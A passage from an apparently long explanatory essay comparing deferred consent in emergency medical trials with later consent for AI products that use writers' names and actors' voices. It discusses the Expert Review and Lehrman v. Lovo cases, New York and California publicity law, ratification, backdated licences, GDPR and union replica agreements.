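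Britain's Health Research Authority describes a similar procedure in guidance from before the regulations of April 2026. Researchers must seek a representative's consent as soon as possible. They should usually also ask patients who recover, giving them an information sheet that explains what has happened so far and what the researchers want permission for. If no relative is available, a professional with no part in the study, such as a member of the patient's medical team, may decide instead, according to *Exploring the inclusion of under-served groups in trials methodology research*.

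FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) gives the American regulator's reasons and answers about 90 public comments. Two of its answers bear on AI companies. If researchers can reasonably identify likely patients in advance, they must ask them then and may enrol only those who say yes, which excludes people who never decide as well as those who refuse. The agency also said it would not consider a rule allowing researchers to skip consent because they expect a refusal. The Indian Health Service had pointed out that many minority communities distrust research, so enrolling people there without asking would more often be against their will.

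### What happens to the data of people who refuse

The FDA doesn't let people remove data that researchers have already collected, because it needs the full record to judge whether a product is safe and effective. The Swiss rule that CERTA followed goes to the other extreme. The protocol of a Dutch stroke trial, *Dual thrombolytic therapy with mutant pro-urokinase and small bolus alteplase*, falls between the two. If a patient refuses consent, its researchers erase the record but keep an anonymised note of any symptomatic brain haemorrhage or death in hospital. Patients harmed by the drug may be more likely to refuse, so erasing everything about them could hide a danger to other patients. In *A randomised crossover trial of staff time with proned patients*, patients who refuse can have all their data removed. If they don't ask for that, the researchers keep only the minimum they need for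 the main result.

Under EU law, someone who consents in advance and then withdraws can't stop researchers from using data they obtained while the consent was in force. But someone enrolled without consent in an emergency who later refuses can object to the use of the data. This makes sense if the refusal is the first decision the person has had a chance to make.

### How many people agreed, and how they felt about it

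In the CATCH trial, researchers in English and Welsh children's intensive-care units compared three types of catheter placed in a large vein. Harron, Woolfall and colleagues (2015) report in *Deferred Consent for Randomized Controlled Trials in Emergency Care Settings* that 984 of the 1,178 families approached after an emergency admission consented (84 per cent), compared with 69 per cent of families who were asked beforehand because their child's admission was planned. The two groups of children differed, and so did the choice their parents faced. Parents asked beforehand could keep their child out of the trial, while those asked afterwards could only withhold data and blood samples. The gap therefore doesn't show that parents prefer to be asked late.

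Excluding the children without consent would have made the death rate look lower than it was. Of the 984 children whose families consented, 9 per cent died, compared with 18 per cent of the 314 without consent, some of whose families the researchers never managed to ask. The death rate across both groups was nearly 12 per cent.

In CERTA the bias was in the opposite direction. The researchers lost 27 of their 402 patients to refusals or missing forms. All 27 were survivors, because the exceptions let the researchers keep the data of patients who died early. Deaths therefore made up too large a share of the remaining sample. Guinchard and colleagues also cite a Dutch intensive-care study in which a treatment effect disappeared once researchers left out patients without deferred consent.

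In surveys, people enrolled this way mostly view it favourably. For *Perspectives of ICU Patients on Deferred Consent* (2024), van der Wal, Grim and colleagues sent questionnaires to surviving patients six months after their enrolment in a Dutch trial of oxygen levels. Of the 197 who replied, 61 per cent were content that the study had started without their consent and 25 per cent were neutral. One person was not content, and 89 per cent said they would have agreed beforehand.

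These figures are weaker than they look. The survey included only patients who had stayed in the trial. There were 664 of them, and another 125 had left because they or their representatives declined consent. Among the respondents, 59 per cent didn't know that they had been in the trial. Of the 61 who had signed the form themselves, only 21 remembered doing so. Two respondents wrote that they had felt forced to agree because the study had already begun.

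Patients may be less accepting of deferred consent when the treatment is riskier. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a trial of a procedure to remove blood clots after a stroke, in which 78 per cent of the patients disagreed with deferred consent. But Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, found support even in a trial of a very invasive treatment for cardiac arrest. Of 32 survivors and relatives, 26 approved of the consent procedure and three disagreed. The sample was small, and most respondents were recalling events from more than four years earlier.

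### Whether it counts as consent

Some critics think "consent" is the wrong word. *How experience makes a difference* reports the charge that deferred consent is a dishonest attempt to justify recruiting people without consent. The main function of consent in research is to let people decide whether to enter a study, which they can't do once they are already in it.

The critics are right about the word, but the researchers aren't necessarily deceiving anyone. *Doing challenging research studies in a patient-centred way* describes how, before a trial of emergency treatment for children, an interviewer told parents they would later be asked for permission "to use the data already collected and to continue in the trial". Parents can give or refuse that permission in the ordinary way, because it concerns things that haven't happened yet. The explanation didn't imply that their answer would change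 the status of the enrolment.

Enrolment has to be justified by conditions that already held when the trial began, such as the emergency, the chance of benefit and the approval of an ethics committee. Later consent can't be the justification, because in CERTA nobody ever consented for 134 of the 368 patients analysed. If enrolment depended on later consent, the researchers would have wronged more than a third of their patients, including everyone who died too early to be asked. Chwang's theory may still be true, but emergency research doesn't depend on it.

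Under deferred consent, some people refuse after the research has begun. *Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III* reports that researchers enrolled 504 newborns by deferred consent and that the parents of 18 then refused. The article calls this an ethical problem as well as a loss of data, since those parents had to face the fact that their child had been in research they didn't approve of. The Danish ethics board did not allow deferred consent in the trial, because parents can generally still make decisions just after a very premature birth.

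Another objection is that people have no way to stay out of the research. The FDA suggested advance directives and medical bracelets that record a refusal. These probably protect few people, since CERTA's researchers found a clear statement of willingness to take part in research for only 14 per cent of the patients they analysed, and it was almost never in the medical file.

Opponents of the American rule also compared it to the radiation experiments American researchers had carried out on people without their consent. The FDA replied that trials under the rule must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, but not every study that uses deferred consent does. *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* (Alcock, Blackwood and colleagues, 2026) describes two Canadian studies of brain scans that could not help the patients. The staff didn't ask even the relatives who were at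 the hospital, because the delay would have spoiled the measurement. Of 291 eligible patients, 252 had deferred consent and only five families refused, but a low refusal rate doesn't settle whether the staff should have asked the relatives who were there.

Timing the request is also difficult, because relatives in shock may not take in what they are agreeing to. Jansen, Kompanje and Bakker (2009), in *Deferred proxy consent*, recommend waiting until relatives can understand the request, and using the data anyway if the study procedures finish first. This is kinder to relatives, but some of them never get to decide.

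### The same conditions applied to Expert Review

Superhuman had time to ask for consent, and delaying the launch by a month would have harmed no one. The company also knew, or could have found out, whose names its program would show. Under the FDA's reasoning, that alone would have required it to ask those people first and leave out anyone who didn't reply.

A general chatbot is a harder case, because its maker can't predict which living novelist a user will ask it to imitate. This resembles the American rule's condition that researchers can't identify the patients beforehand. But the chatbot can decline until the novelist agrees, with little harm to anyone, whereas a patient may die waiting. A company that trains a model on millions of voices might instead argue that asking everyone is impracticable. The American rule does require that researchers could not practicably run the trial without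 the waiver, but it also requires an emergency and a prospect of benefit.

The writers also had little to gain, except perhaps publicity. The Canadian scans are the closest comparison, since they too served other people. A company could say that a name on an editing tip is about as harmless as a scan and helps many users. The argument is weaker for a cloned voice or a synthetic face, which can humiliate a person or lead to lost work. Low risk alone isn't enough in medicine either. In current guidance on low-risk drug trials, the Health Research Authority rules out opt-out recruitment, in which researchers presume consent.

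No rule required Superhuman to get an outsider's approval, and the company didn't disclose in its launch announcement that real names would appear. An American emergency trial needs outside approval and public disclosure before it enrols its first patient. A company could voluntarily adopt some of these safeguards by publishing the list of names before launch, or by letting a writers' organisation review the product.

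Refusal worked better in one respect, since Superhuman could remove the names quickly. American trials keep the data of people who leave, and the FDA's reason is that dropping it can mislead doctors about whether a treatment kills people. An AI company that resists removing somebody's data might cite this practice, but the FDA's reason doesn't apply to an AI editor, which just has fewer names once people who refuse are removed. Removing a person from a trained model may be technically difficult, but that is a different reason for keeping their data.

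Researchers also keep the data of patients who died before anyone could ask for their consent, because excluding it would make the results wrong. Expert Review, by contrast, would have worked just as well without the late Wolf Schneider's name.

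## What the law lets later consent do

American laws on names, voices and faces give AI companies no exception like the written one that lets doctors enrol unconscious patients in research during emergencies. The two statutes that matter most to Angwin's lawsuit both require consent before use.

### Consent first in New York and California

Section 50 of the New York Civil Rights Law makes it a misdemeanor for a business to use a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade "without having first obtained the written consent of such person". Under section 51, the person can sue to stop the use and to recover damages. If the business acted knowingly, a jury may add exemplary damages to punish it.

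Section 51 contains one opt-out, which lets photographers display samples of their work in and around the studio until the person pictured objects in writing. The legislature did not let silence count as consent for any other use. Another exception lets businesses use the names of authors and artists in connection with works they have sold, so a bookshop can advertise a Stephen King novel under King's name. Expert Review used King's name for advice he never wrote, which the exception hardly covers.

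California's Civil Code section 3344 covers anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or to advertise or sell them, without "prior consent". The person whose identity was used can recover $750 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus the company's profits from the use. To establish those profits, they need only prove the gross revenue, and the company must then prove its costs. The loser also pays the winner's legal fees, whether the loser is the claimant or the company. Under the version in force since January 2026, a company has two business days to obey a court order to remove somebody's name or likeness.

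For a tool with 500 writers' names, the minimum would be $375,000. The profits could add a lot or almost nothing, depending on how many customers subscribed because of the names. Angwin notes in her complaint that Grammarly claims to earn $700 million a year, but only the part that Expert Review brought in would count.

Neither statute mentions style, so a company that merely imitates a novelist's manner has probably broken neither.

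A court has already applied section 3344 to generative AI. Reface is a phone app that puts users' faces on celebrities' bodies in film and television clips. The free version stamps each result with the words "made with reface app", and users must subscribe to remove them. Kyland Young, a runner-up on the reality show *Big Brother* according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb in *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc*, sued the app's maker because its library included clips of him. He argued that the stamped clips were advertisements for the paid version.

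NeoCortext asked the court to strike the case early, under a California procedure that protects free speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused in *Kyland Young v. Neocortext, Inc* (2024). It held that users could search the library for particular people, which made it reasonable to infer that NeoCortext knew it was using Young's likeness. Copyright law didn't block his claim, because the claim concerned his face and not a creative work. NeoCortext also argued that the clips transformed his likeness into something new, but the court thought a jury could disagree, since the clips showed Young in the roles he was known for.

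The ruling isn't binding precedent, and it decided only that the case could continue. Its reasoning about knowledge would fit Expert Review well, because the program itself picked and displayed the names, but it fits a general chatbot less well, since the maker may not know which names users will type. The court left open whether section 3344 requires a company to know it is using one specific person's likeness.

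### What a person can still agree to afterwards

Under both statutes, the company breaks the law when it uses the name without prior consent. If the person agrees a month later, her consent doesn't meet that requirement, but she can still release her claim over past uses and permit future ones.

In *Dzurenko v. Jordache, Inc* (1983), a woman who had posed for Jordache, a jeans company, signed the consent form after the photo session and wrote a limit on it. Jordache argued that the limit didn't count because she had added it on her own and after the pictures were taken. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, disagreed. It held that the statute let her limit her consent however she liked, unless she had misled the company into relying on something else. Any use beyond the limit was a use without consent, so she could sue under section 51 as well as for breach of contract.

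The consent form in *Dzurenko* was signed after the photographs were taken, but the court did not treat it as worthless for that reason, because the statute regulates the photographs' commercial use. By the same reasoning, a company that has already recorded an actor, or even trained a voice model in private, may still be in time if it gets her written consent before selling anything in her voice. *Dzurenko* doesn't settle whether the training itself is a use "for the purposes of trade".

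The case also applies to new uses. The court repeated its earlier ruling that a company's protection is "no broader than the consent executed to him", and that a person may limit consent by time, form or place of publication. A writer who permits an AI editor under her name has therefore not permitted an agent that speaks in her voice. If her form covers uses from 1 April, it does not authorize the uses in March.

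New York law requires much less understanding from the person who consents. In *Francica v. Fun World*, a woman signed a form in a hurry, without reading it, and was not paid. The court held that neither fact invalidated her consent to the commercial use of her photographs. Even a friendly note may be enough. In *Cory v. Nintendo of America*, the Appellate Division, an intermediate appeals court, describes a case in which a man had signed a photograph with the note "It's good to be a member of your Rolex Club". The Court of Appeals held that such a writing could be consent under the statute.

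These rulings would do little to help Hyams's farmers, who buy seed without being told that it will ruin their land. Likewise, a company could obtain legally valid consent from a writer who had no idea what its tool had been publishing under her name. The moral objections to such consent remain, but they may not give her a legal claim.

The court in *Francica* noted that permission to use a photograph can be free, but that a wrongdoer must give something in return for a release from liability for personal injury. It didn't consider releases of claims over names, but a company that wants both permission and a release shouldn't assume that one unpaid signature provides them. In *Cory*, the Appellate Division held that where later releases contradicted earlier vouchers, the most recent release controlled. An actor who negotiated a narrow consent before recording could therefore lose its limits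 by signing a broad form to collect her fee.

The columnist who agreed on day 200 can therefore settle everything with the company, but the company still used her name for 200 days without the consent that section 50 requires. Because section 50 is a criminal law, her release would not bind a prosecutor, although the Georgia court in the mule case might have thought a prosecution pointless once she had settled.

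### Ratification, where a late yes does reach back

One old legal doctrine, ratification, does allow later consent to authorize a past act. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. It defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Once the principal ratifies an act, the law treats it as if the agent had had authority all along.

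Suppose a voice actor's manager signs a contract licensing her voice to an AI company for $5,000 without her authorisation. The contract doesn't bind her. She then learns about it, reads the terms and tells the company she accepts. The contract now binds both her and the company from the day her manager signed it.

Van De Veer found it mysterious how a decision on Thursday could affect rights on the previous Monday. Ratification does this through a legal fiction. The fiction works because the law can assign the actor and the company the rights they would have had if the manager had been authorised, without anyone having to believe that he was.

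Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that two concerns underlie the conditions for ratification. The principal should really have consented, and the rules should be fair to the other party to the deal.

For later consent to count, the principal must know all the material facts about what the agent did, and her approval must be specific. An open-ended statement that she is happy with whatever happened isn't enough. She may, however, knowingly take a risk. The Ninth Circuit's *Flemming Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018) cites the Restatement's example of a buyer who knows that a chandelier comes from an old building and approves his agent's purchase without inspecting it. If the wiring turns out to be expensive to replace, he bears the cost. The same court's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative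 decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events.

A principal's silence after learning the facts is not ratification by itself. It can count if earlier dealings gave the other party reason to read it as approval, or if she keeps a benefit that the agent's act produced. But accepting money isn't always approval. DeMott describes the Colorado case *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without authority and ran off with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court refused to treat that as established, because nothing the client signed for the fund said that accepting its money would approve what his lawyer had done. A writer who accepts compensation for an earlier use of her name can make the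 same argument if a company later says the payment shows she approved the use.

A principal usually can't ratify only part of a deal, because that would be unfair to the other party. The actor in the example can't take the $5,000 and strike out the clause allowing the company to clone her voice, because the company never agreed to that deal. If she ratifies, she also takes on the consequences of anything false her manager told the company to get the contract. Dutch law is an exception, and may require the other party to accept a partial ratification.

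Timing also raises a fairness problem. DeMott points out that until the principal answers, she holds something like a financial option. The actor can wait to see whether voice licences become more valuable before deciding if she wants the contract. Under German law, the other party may demand an answer, and a principal who doesn't give one within two weeks is treated as having refused. The drafters of a proposed set of European contract principles once treated failure to answer as ratification, but later reversed that rule.

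If ratification applied to AI companies that use people's identities, it could be very useful to them, because in American law a principal who ratifies usually also gives up her claims against the agent. She keeps those claims if she ratified only to avoid a loss, such as when an agent lends out her money without authority and she files a claim to recover it from the bankrupt borrower. Under French and Belgian law, a principal can ratify while expressly keeping her claims against the agent.

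But the doctrine covers only somebody who "acted or purported to act" as an agent on the person's behalf. *Kristensen* shows how strictly courts apply this. A marketing firm called AC Referral sent unlawful text messages advertising loans, and a recipient sued the lenders whose business the messages served. He argued that the lenders had ratified the messages by accepting the resulting customers. Although the lenders had benefited, the court rejected this argument because AC Referral had no contract with them, had never heard of them and didn't claim to represent them.

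A company that puts a columnist's name on its own product isn't acting for her either. It answers to its shareholders, keeps the revenue and takes no instructions from her. Angwin might say that the company behind Expert Review pretended to speak for her, since the layout allegedly led customers to believe the experts were involved. To use the doctrine, the company would have to agree with her and so admit to misleading its customers, even though its disclaimer denied any affiliation.

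Ratification would also have odd results for the writer. It binds the principal to the people who dealt with the agent, so a columnist who ratified six months of automated comments might become answerable to users for all of them, including any that told a reporter to invent a source. DeMott notes that in the United States the people who dealt with the agent are nearly always the ones who invoke the doctrine, to hold an employer responsible for what an employee did. And since a principal usually can't ratify only part of what an agent did, the columnist would have less control than she has under New York's statute, which, under *Dzurenko*, lets her limit her consent in any way she likes.

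Ratification fits better when there is an intermediary. Managers, talent agencies and publishers sometimes have authority for some deals but not others. If one of them licenses a client's voice or name without authority, the client can adopt the contract or refuse it. The AI company that bought the licence is then the third party, and whether it has a contract depends on the client's decision.

### *Davis v. Blige* and the backdated licence

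Companies that want later consent to cover past uses can also try writing an earlier date into a licence. The leading American decision on this tactic is *Davis v. Blige* (2007), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled on a dispute over songs.

Sharice Davis says she wrote two songs with Bruce Chambliss in 1998. In 2001 the singer Mary J. Blige released *No More Drama*, which sold more than three million copies. Davis believed that two songs on the album copied hers and that one was virtually identical. The album credited Blige, her brother Bruce Miller and others, but not Davis. She sued for copyright infringement.

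Chambliss was Miller's father. According to the defendants, he signed papers on 23 June 2004 transferring his share of the two songs to Miller for one dollar each. By their terms, the transfers took effect on the date he first created the songs. When asked under oath the next day whether there was a written agreement, he first answered, "No, he's my son", and then said there was one.

The papers mattered because each co-owner of a song may use it, and neither can sue the other for infringement. If Miller had owned a share since 1998, he had never infringed, and neither had the record companies that got their rights from him. The trial judge accepted this and dismissed Davis's claims, but the appeals court reinstated them.

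Judge José Cabranes distinguished a release from a licence. When an owner settles with an infringer, both accept that the use was unauthorised, and the owner gives up the right to sue over it. A licence permits a use that hasn't happened yet. A backdated licence mixes the two, and would "erase" the unauthorised use "from history". Chambliss could release his own claims against Miller, but not Davis's. The court held that a copyright licence or transfer "can only act prospectively". Paying for past infringement also doesn't give the infringer the right to continue.

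Cabranes also gave two practical reasons. If people could backdate licences, nobody could be sure whether an infringement had taken place, because any infringer might later become an authorised user and then authorise others. Infringement would also become cheaper, because an infringer could pay whichever co-owner would settle for least, two dollars in this case, and use that person's signature to defeat the other co-owners' claims.

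Several trial judges had previously taken the opposite view. A co-owner may license future use of a song without asking the other owner, and the licensee then owes the other owner nothing. It isn't obvious why he shouldn't be able to license past use in the same way. The usual answer is that Davis had no right to stop Chambliss licensing future use, but by 2004 she already had a claim for past use, which the backdated document would have taken from her. She could still have asked Miller, as a co-owner, for a share of his profits, but the court thought this a poor substitute because she would have had to prove the profits herself and could have recovered nothing from the record companies.

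Cabranes also distinguished most of the earlier cases because they involved settlements of existing disputes. The rule that licences cover only future use is still broader than the dispute required, since nobody doubted that Chambliss could give up his own claims. When there is only one owner and one infringer, what they call their settlement hardly matters, and the court said they could call it whatever they wished.

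The defendants also argued that the 2004 papers ratified an oral agreement Chambliss and Miller had made years earlier. The court rejected this too, because copyright transfers must be in writing and an oral transfer that had no effect when it was made couldn't take effect later at Davis's expense. A company could make the same argument about New York's written consent requirement, claiming that a writer agreed by phone before launch. But if the writer confirms the agreement, nobody else loses a claim, and such a loss was the court's main concern in *Davis*.

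The ruling doesn't bind a court deciding a case about names or voices, because the right of publicity is state law. The central harm in the ruling, to a co-owner, is also usually missing. A columnist has no co-owner of her name, so if she signs a licence dated back to launch day, she gives up only what belongs to her. Between her and the licensee, it would probably work as a release.

The case is more useful where several people have an interest in the same material. A record company may own the copyright in a recording while the singer keeps the right to control commercial use of her voice. Section 51 lets the record company license the recording if the singer's contract gave it that right. If the contract didn't, a licence the record company later grants to an AI company can't release her claim, because the record company can't give away rights it doesn't own.

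The worry about cheap infringement applies to identity too. If later consent made the earlier use lawful, a company could launch with 500 names, wait to see who objected, and pay only those people. A release also ends the claims of the writers who sign it, but it doesn't affect the others' claims, and the company has still broken the law. The difference could matter in Angwin's case. Her proposed class consists of people whose names Expert Review used and who "did not consent to such use". If Superhuman persuaded some of them to sign consents now, dated back to August 2025, it might argue that they had never belonged to the class. On the reasoning in *Davis*, they would be people who had not consented and later gave up their claims.

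### European data protection

European law treats the same conduct as processing personal data, which includes a person's name, face and voice. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for processing, and consent is one of several. Consent counts only if the person gives it before the processing begins, for a specific purpose, and by a clear action rather than silence.

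Under Article 7, the person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make what the company did under that consent unlawful, and consent doesn't justify what the company did before it was given. If the columnist agrees on day 200 and withdraws on day 300, the processing between those days remains lawful, but the processing in the first 200 days needs another justification.

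Companies most often justify processing data by citing legitimate interests, which lets them proceed without asking if they have a genuine need that the person's interests don't outweigh. Because the person never gave consent, they have none to withdraw, so Article 21 gives them a right to object instead. They must give a reason based on their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, the company must stop regardless.

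In practice this is a legal opt-out, but it differs from the one Superhuman offered because a person's failure to object doesn't justify the processing. The company has to show that its interests outweigh hers whether or not she objects. If they do, her later consent adds little.

Wolf Schneider would fall outside both systems. Section 50 protects living people, and the GDPR doesn't cover the dead, although member states may make their own rules about them.

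The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, four questions, including what happens if a company has already trained a model unlawfully. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) answers that question with three scenarios, which law firms and commentators have summarised. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* covers the scenario in which the model is anonymised, and Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models* explains the duties of a company that uses somebody else's model.

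| Who deploys the model | Personal data in the model | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained it | Still there | May make the deployment unlawful too, depending on the case |
| Another company | Still there | That company must check how the model came about, including whether a regulator or court has found an infringement |
| Either | Removed by anonymising the model | None, if the company can show that the later use involves no personal data |

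In the first scenario, much depends on whether training and deployment serve separate purposes. If they do, an actor who agrees to a voice product after the company has trained it may well give the deployment a proper legal basis, at least for her own data, but she can't give the training one. The EDPB (2025) stresses in a presentation on the opinion that regulators can still act on the training in every case. They can impose fines, temporary limits or erasure. Velli (2024) adds that people can themselves demand erasure of unlawfully processed data, though this may be technically complex for a trained model.

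Anonymising is an option for a general language model that happened to be trained on somebody's articles. A company whose product speaks in one actor's voice or signs comments with one journalist's name can hardly use it, because customers are paying for the data the company would have to remove.

The second scenario is close to Superhuman's position, since the company says it relied on models that other firms had trained. If European law applied, Superhuman could not simply shift responsibility to those firms. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* warns that regulators may take action against companies that deploy a model without assessing whether its maker processed personal data unlawfully.

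In July 2026 the EDPB issued its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October. They cover the collection of training data by programs that copy large amounts of public web content, often without the knowledge of the people it concerns. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the draft treats legitimate interests as the most likely legal basis for scraping and effectively rules out consent. A company that copies millions of pages can't find and ask everyone mentioned on them.

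The draft therefore shifts the effort from asking people for consent to protecting them. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* lists measures that make a company more likely to pass the balancing test: filtering the data, replacing names with codes, publishing lists of what it scrapes, offering opt-out tools, and preventing the model from memorising personal details. The opt-out tool counts as one of these safeguards, not as a substitute for the consent the company didn't get.

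These guidelines concern training. A company that then sells a named person's voice or advice faces a much harder balancing test, because its use of that person's identity is no longer incidental and it knows whom to ask for consent.

The Board admits in its draft that developers can't easily make a model unlearn what it has learned, but Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) argues that the draft's requirements don't always reflect this. The difficulty of unlearning matters most for the right to object. People can stay out of the training data if they object before the scraping starts. If they first hear of it after training, they have a right to make the company stop, but the model has already learned from their data.

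## Opt-in by contract: voice actors and digital replicas

Voice actors are better placed to consent in advance than people whose data companies scrape from the web. A producer normally has to hire them to get a recording, so the two sides can agree beforehand on what the producer may do with the voice. Actors' unions and some American states have written detailed opt-in rules for these agreements. But a company can still use a recording in ways the actor didn't agree to, as two New York voice actors say Lovo, a Californian speech-software company, did with theirs.

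### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Lovo sold subscriptions to Genny, a program that reads text aloud in synthetic voices. In *Opinion and Order*, federal judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) sets out the actors' account, which he had to treat as true at that early stage of the case.

In October 2019 someone using the screen name "tomlsg" approached Linnea Sage about making voice recordings on Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell their services. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, the buyer answered that they were test scripts for radio ads, that nobody outside the company would hear them, and that they would "not require rights of any sort". She delivered them for $400. The complaint identifies tomlsg as Tom Lee, a co-founder of Lovo.

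In May 2020 a Lovo employee, also anonymous, hired Paul Lehrman for $1,200 to make recordings for "research purposes". Before handing anything over, Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the company wouldn't use the scripts for anything else and confirmation that it wouldn't rearrange them for another purpose.

Three years later the two actors heard an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. Lovo was selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Kyle Snow was the software's default voice, and the complaint estimates that hundreds of thousands of projects could be using it. When the actors' lawyer wrote to Lovo in August 2023, the company replied that its use was "fully permissioned", that sales were negligible and that it had removed the two voices anyway, though the actors say both stayed available.

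Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo in May 2024, for themselves and for other actors whose voices the company had used. In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken decided which claims could continue.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survives | The Fiverr messages set out the recordings, the price and the limits on use |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Survives | "Voice" includes a digital clone, even one with an invented name |
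| New York consumer protection law | Survives | Lovo promised its customers full commercial rights, which it may not have had |
| Copyright in Sage's own recording, which Lovo played to investors | Survives | Her licence didn't cover promoting a product |
| Copyright, for training Genny | Fails, but the actors may try again | The complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright, for the cloned speech | Fails | Copyright in a recording doesn't stop others from imitating its sounds |
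| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Fails | The voices didn't work as trademarks, and a false claim to hold a licence isn't false advertising under this law |
| Fraud | Fails | A false promise to keep to a contract is a breach of contract |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Fails | New York's statute replaces these claims |

The New York statute fits the injury best. Lovo argued that it didn't protect living people against clones, because the legislature had written a separate section on digital replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can count as a person's portrait, so the legislature had no need to add the living. He also thought that letting Lovo avoid liability by renaming the voices would open a huge loophole.

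According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*, the trademark ruling distinguishes between a voice that is the product and a voice that tells buyers where a product comes from. Oetken also worried that people can sell trademark rights permanently. Jacques Cousteau assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, and after his death the Society went to court and stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business. An actor who held a trademark in her voice could sign it away the same way.

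The result in the last row of the table is unfavorable to Julia Angwin, whose fourth claim against Superhuman is for unjust enrichment. Another judge of the same court is hearing her case and may reach the same conclusion if New York law governs that claim.

The deadline for suing also affects whether a company needs later consent. A claim under section 51 expires one year after first publication, and Oetken found no rule that delays the deadline until the person finds out. Lovo had played Sage's clone in public by 2020, long before she knew, but Oetken let her claim continue because Genny keeps producing new clips, and each may count as a new publication. If he is right, a company that keeps generating speech in someone's voice remains open to new claims, while one that stopped two years ago may not need a release.

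No court has decided whether Lovo broke its promises. The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo asked the judge to dismiss the copyright claim over training, according to the timeline on the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. On 27 May 2026 the company filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a firm's assets to pay its creditors. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the filing automatically halted the lawsuit, and the judge stayed the case the next day, less than three weeks before a hearing on Lovo's motion. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, so those liabilities can't include much for the actors.

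A bankrupt company's software may also go to a buyer. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive*, a bulletin from the American union of screen and voice performers, tells members working under the union's contract for independent games that a new owner would need their consent before using their replicas. Lehrman and Sage, who took their jobs on Fiverr's terms, would have to rely on section 50, which would also apply to any buyer who sold the clones in New York.

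### From a test script to a product

Sage had agreed to let people inside one company listen to some test scripts. By the spring of 2020 Lovo had played one of her recordings to investors alongside its cloned version, and it later put the presentation on YouTube. It also sold the clone to subscribers, who could make it say whatever they liked. Lehrman had agreed to academic research, and the actors say Lovo used his recordings to train Genny as well as to build Kyle Snow.

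Lovo's defence relied on Fiverr's terms of service, which generally give the buyer all the copyright in a freelancer's work but treat voice-overs differently. Voice-over buyers get "basic rights" to use the recording "forever and for any purpose" except commercials, and must pay more to promote a product. Lovo conceded that it hadn't bought the more expensive rights, so its investor presentation went beyond even the standard terms.

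It was less clear whether the standard terms allowed training, because "any purpose" could include it. Oetken didn't have to decide, since the messages had plausibly replaced those terms with narrower ones. He thought it obvious that making test scripts for radio ads doesn't include building a commercial AI model. So Sage and Lehrman still have a case in large part because they asked questions before delivering. A freelancer who had sent the same files without asking would have had only the standard terms to rely on, and the ruling doesn't settle whether those permit training.

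Missing consent can also expose a company's customers to liability. Lovo told subscribers that they were getting full commercial rights in everything they made with Genny, but Oetken pointed out that subscribers could be liable under New York law for using the clones. Lovo had a chance to repair this in August 2023 by telling the actors what it had done and offering them a new contract, but it insisted that the old permission was enough.

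### The union contracts

SAG-AFTRA tries to stop this stretching through agreements that require the producer to describe each use. Members who work in video games approved a new Interactive Media Agreement in July 2025, after a strike of nearly a year. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reviews its consent rules in *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The agreement covers vocal digital replicas, meaning AI voices that a company makes mainly from a performer's union work and uses to generate new dialogue. It also covers visual replicas for scripted scenes. It excludes ordinary tools such as noise reduction and pitch adjustment, which need no special consent.

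For a replica, the producer needs the performer's consent in a separate document or a rider she has specifically signed. The text must be clear and conspicuous and give a "reasonably specific description" of the use, including whether the game will generate speech in real time, as a chatbot does, and whether the performer will have to deal with sensitive material such as racial slurs. When speech is generated in real time, the lines aren't written beforehand, so the performer can't read what her character will say. But she can at least know what kind of use she is agreeing to, which Angwin did not.

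For most uses, the producer can't obtain consent for future games when it first hires the performer, so it has to negotiate for it later.

The agreement also sets pay by the amount of speech, counting a line as roughly ten words. A producer that generates 3,000 words for one character owes the actor for about 300 lines, even if she never enters a studio. Within 90 days of release, the producer must send a report listing which characters used a replica and how it calculated the payment. Had a similar rule applied to Lovo, Lehrman would have learned about Kyle Snow from such a report. But because the report comes after release, an actor may still discover a use she didn't agree to only once players have heard it.

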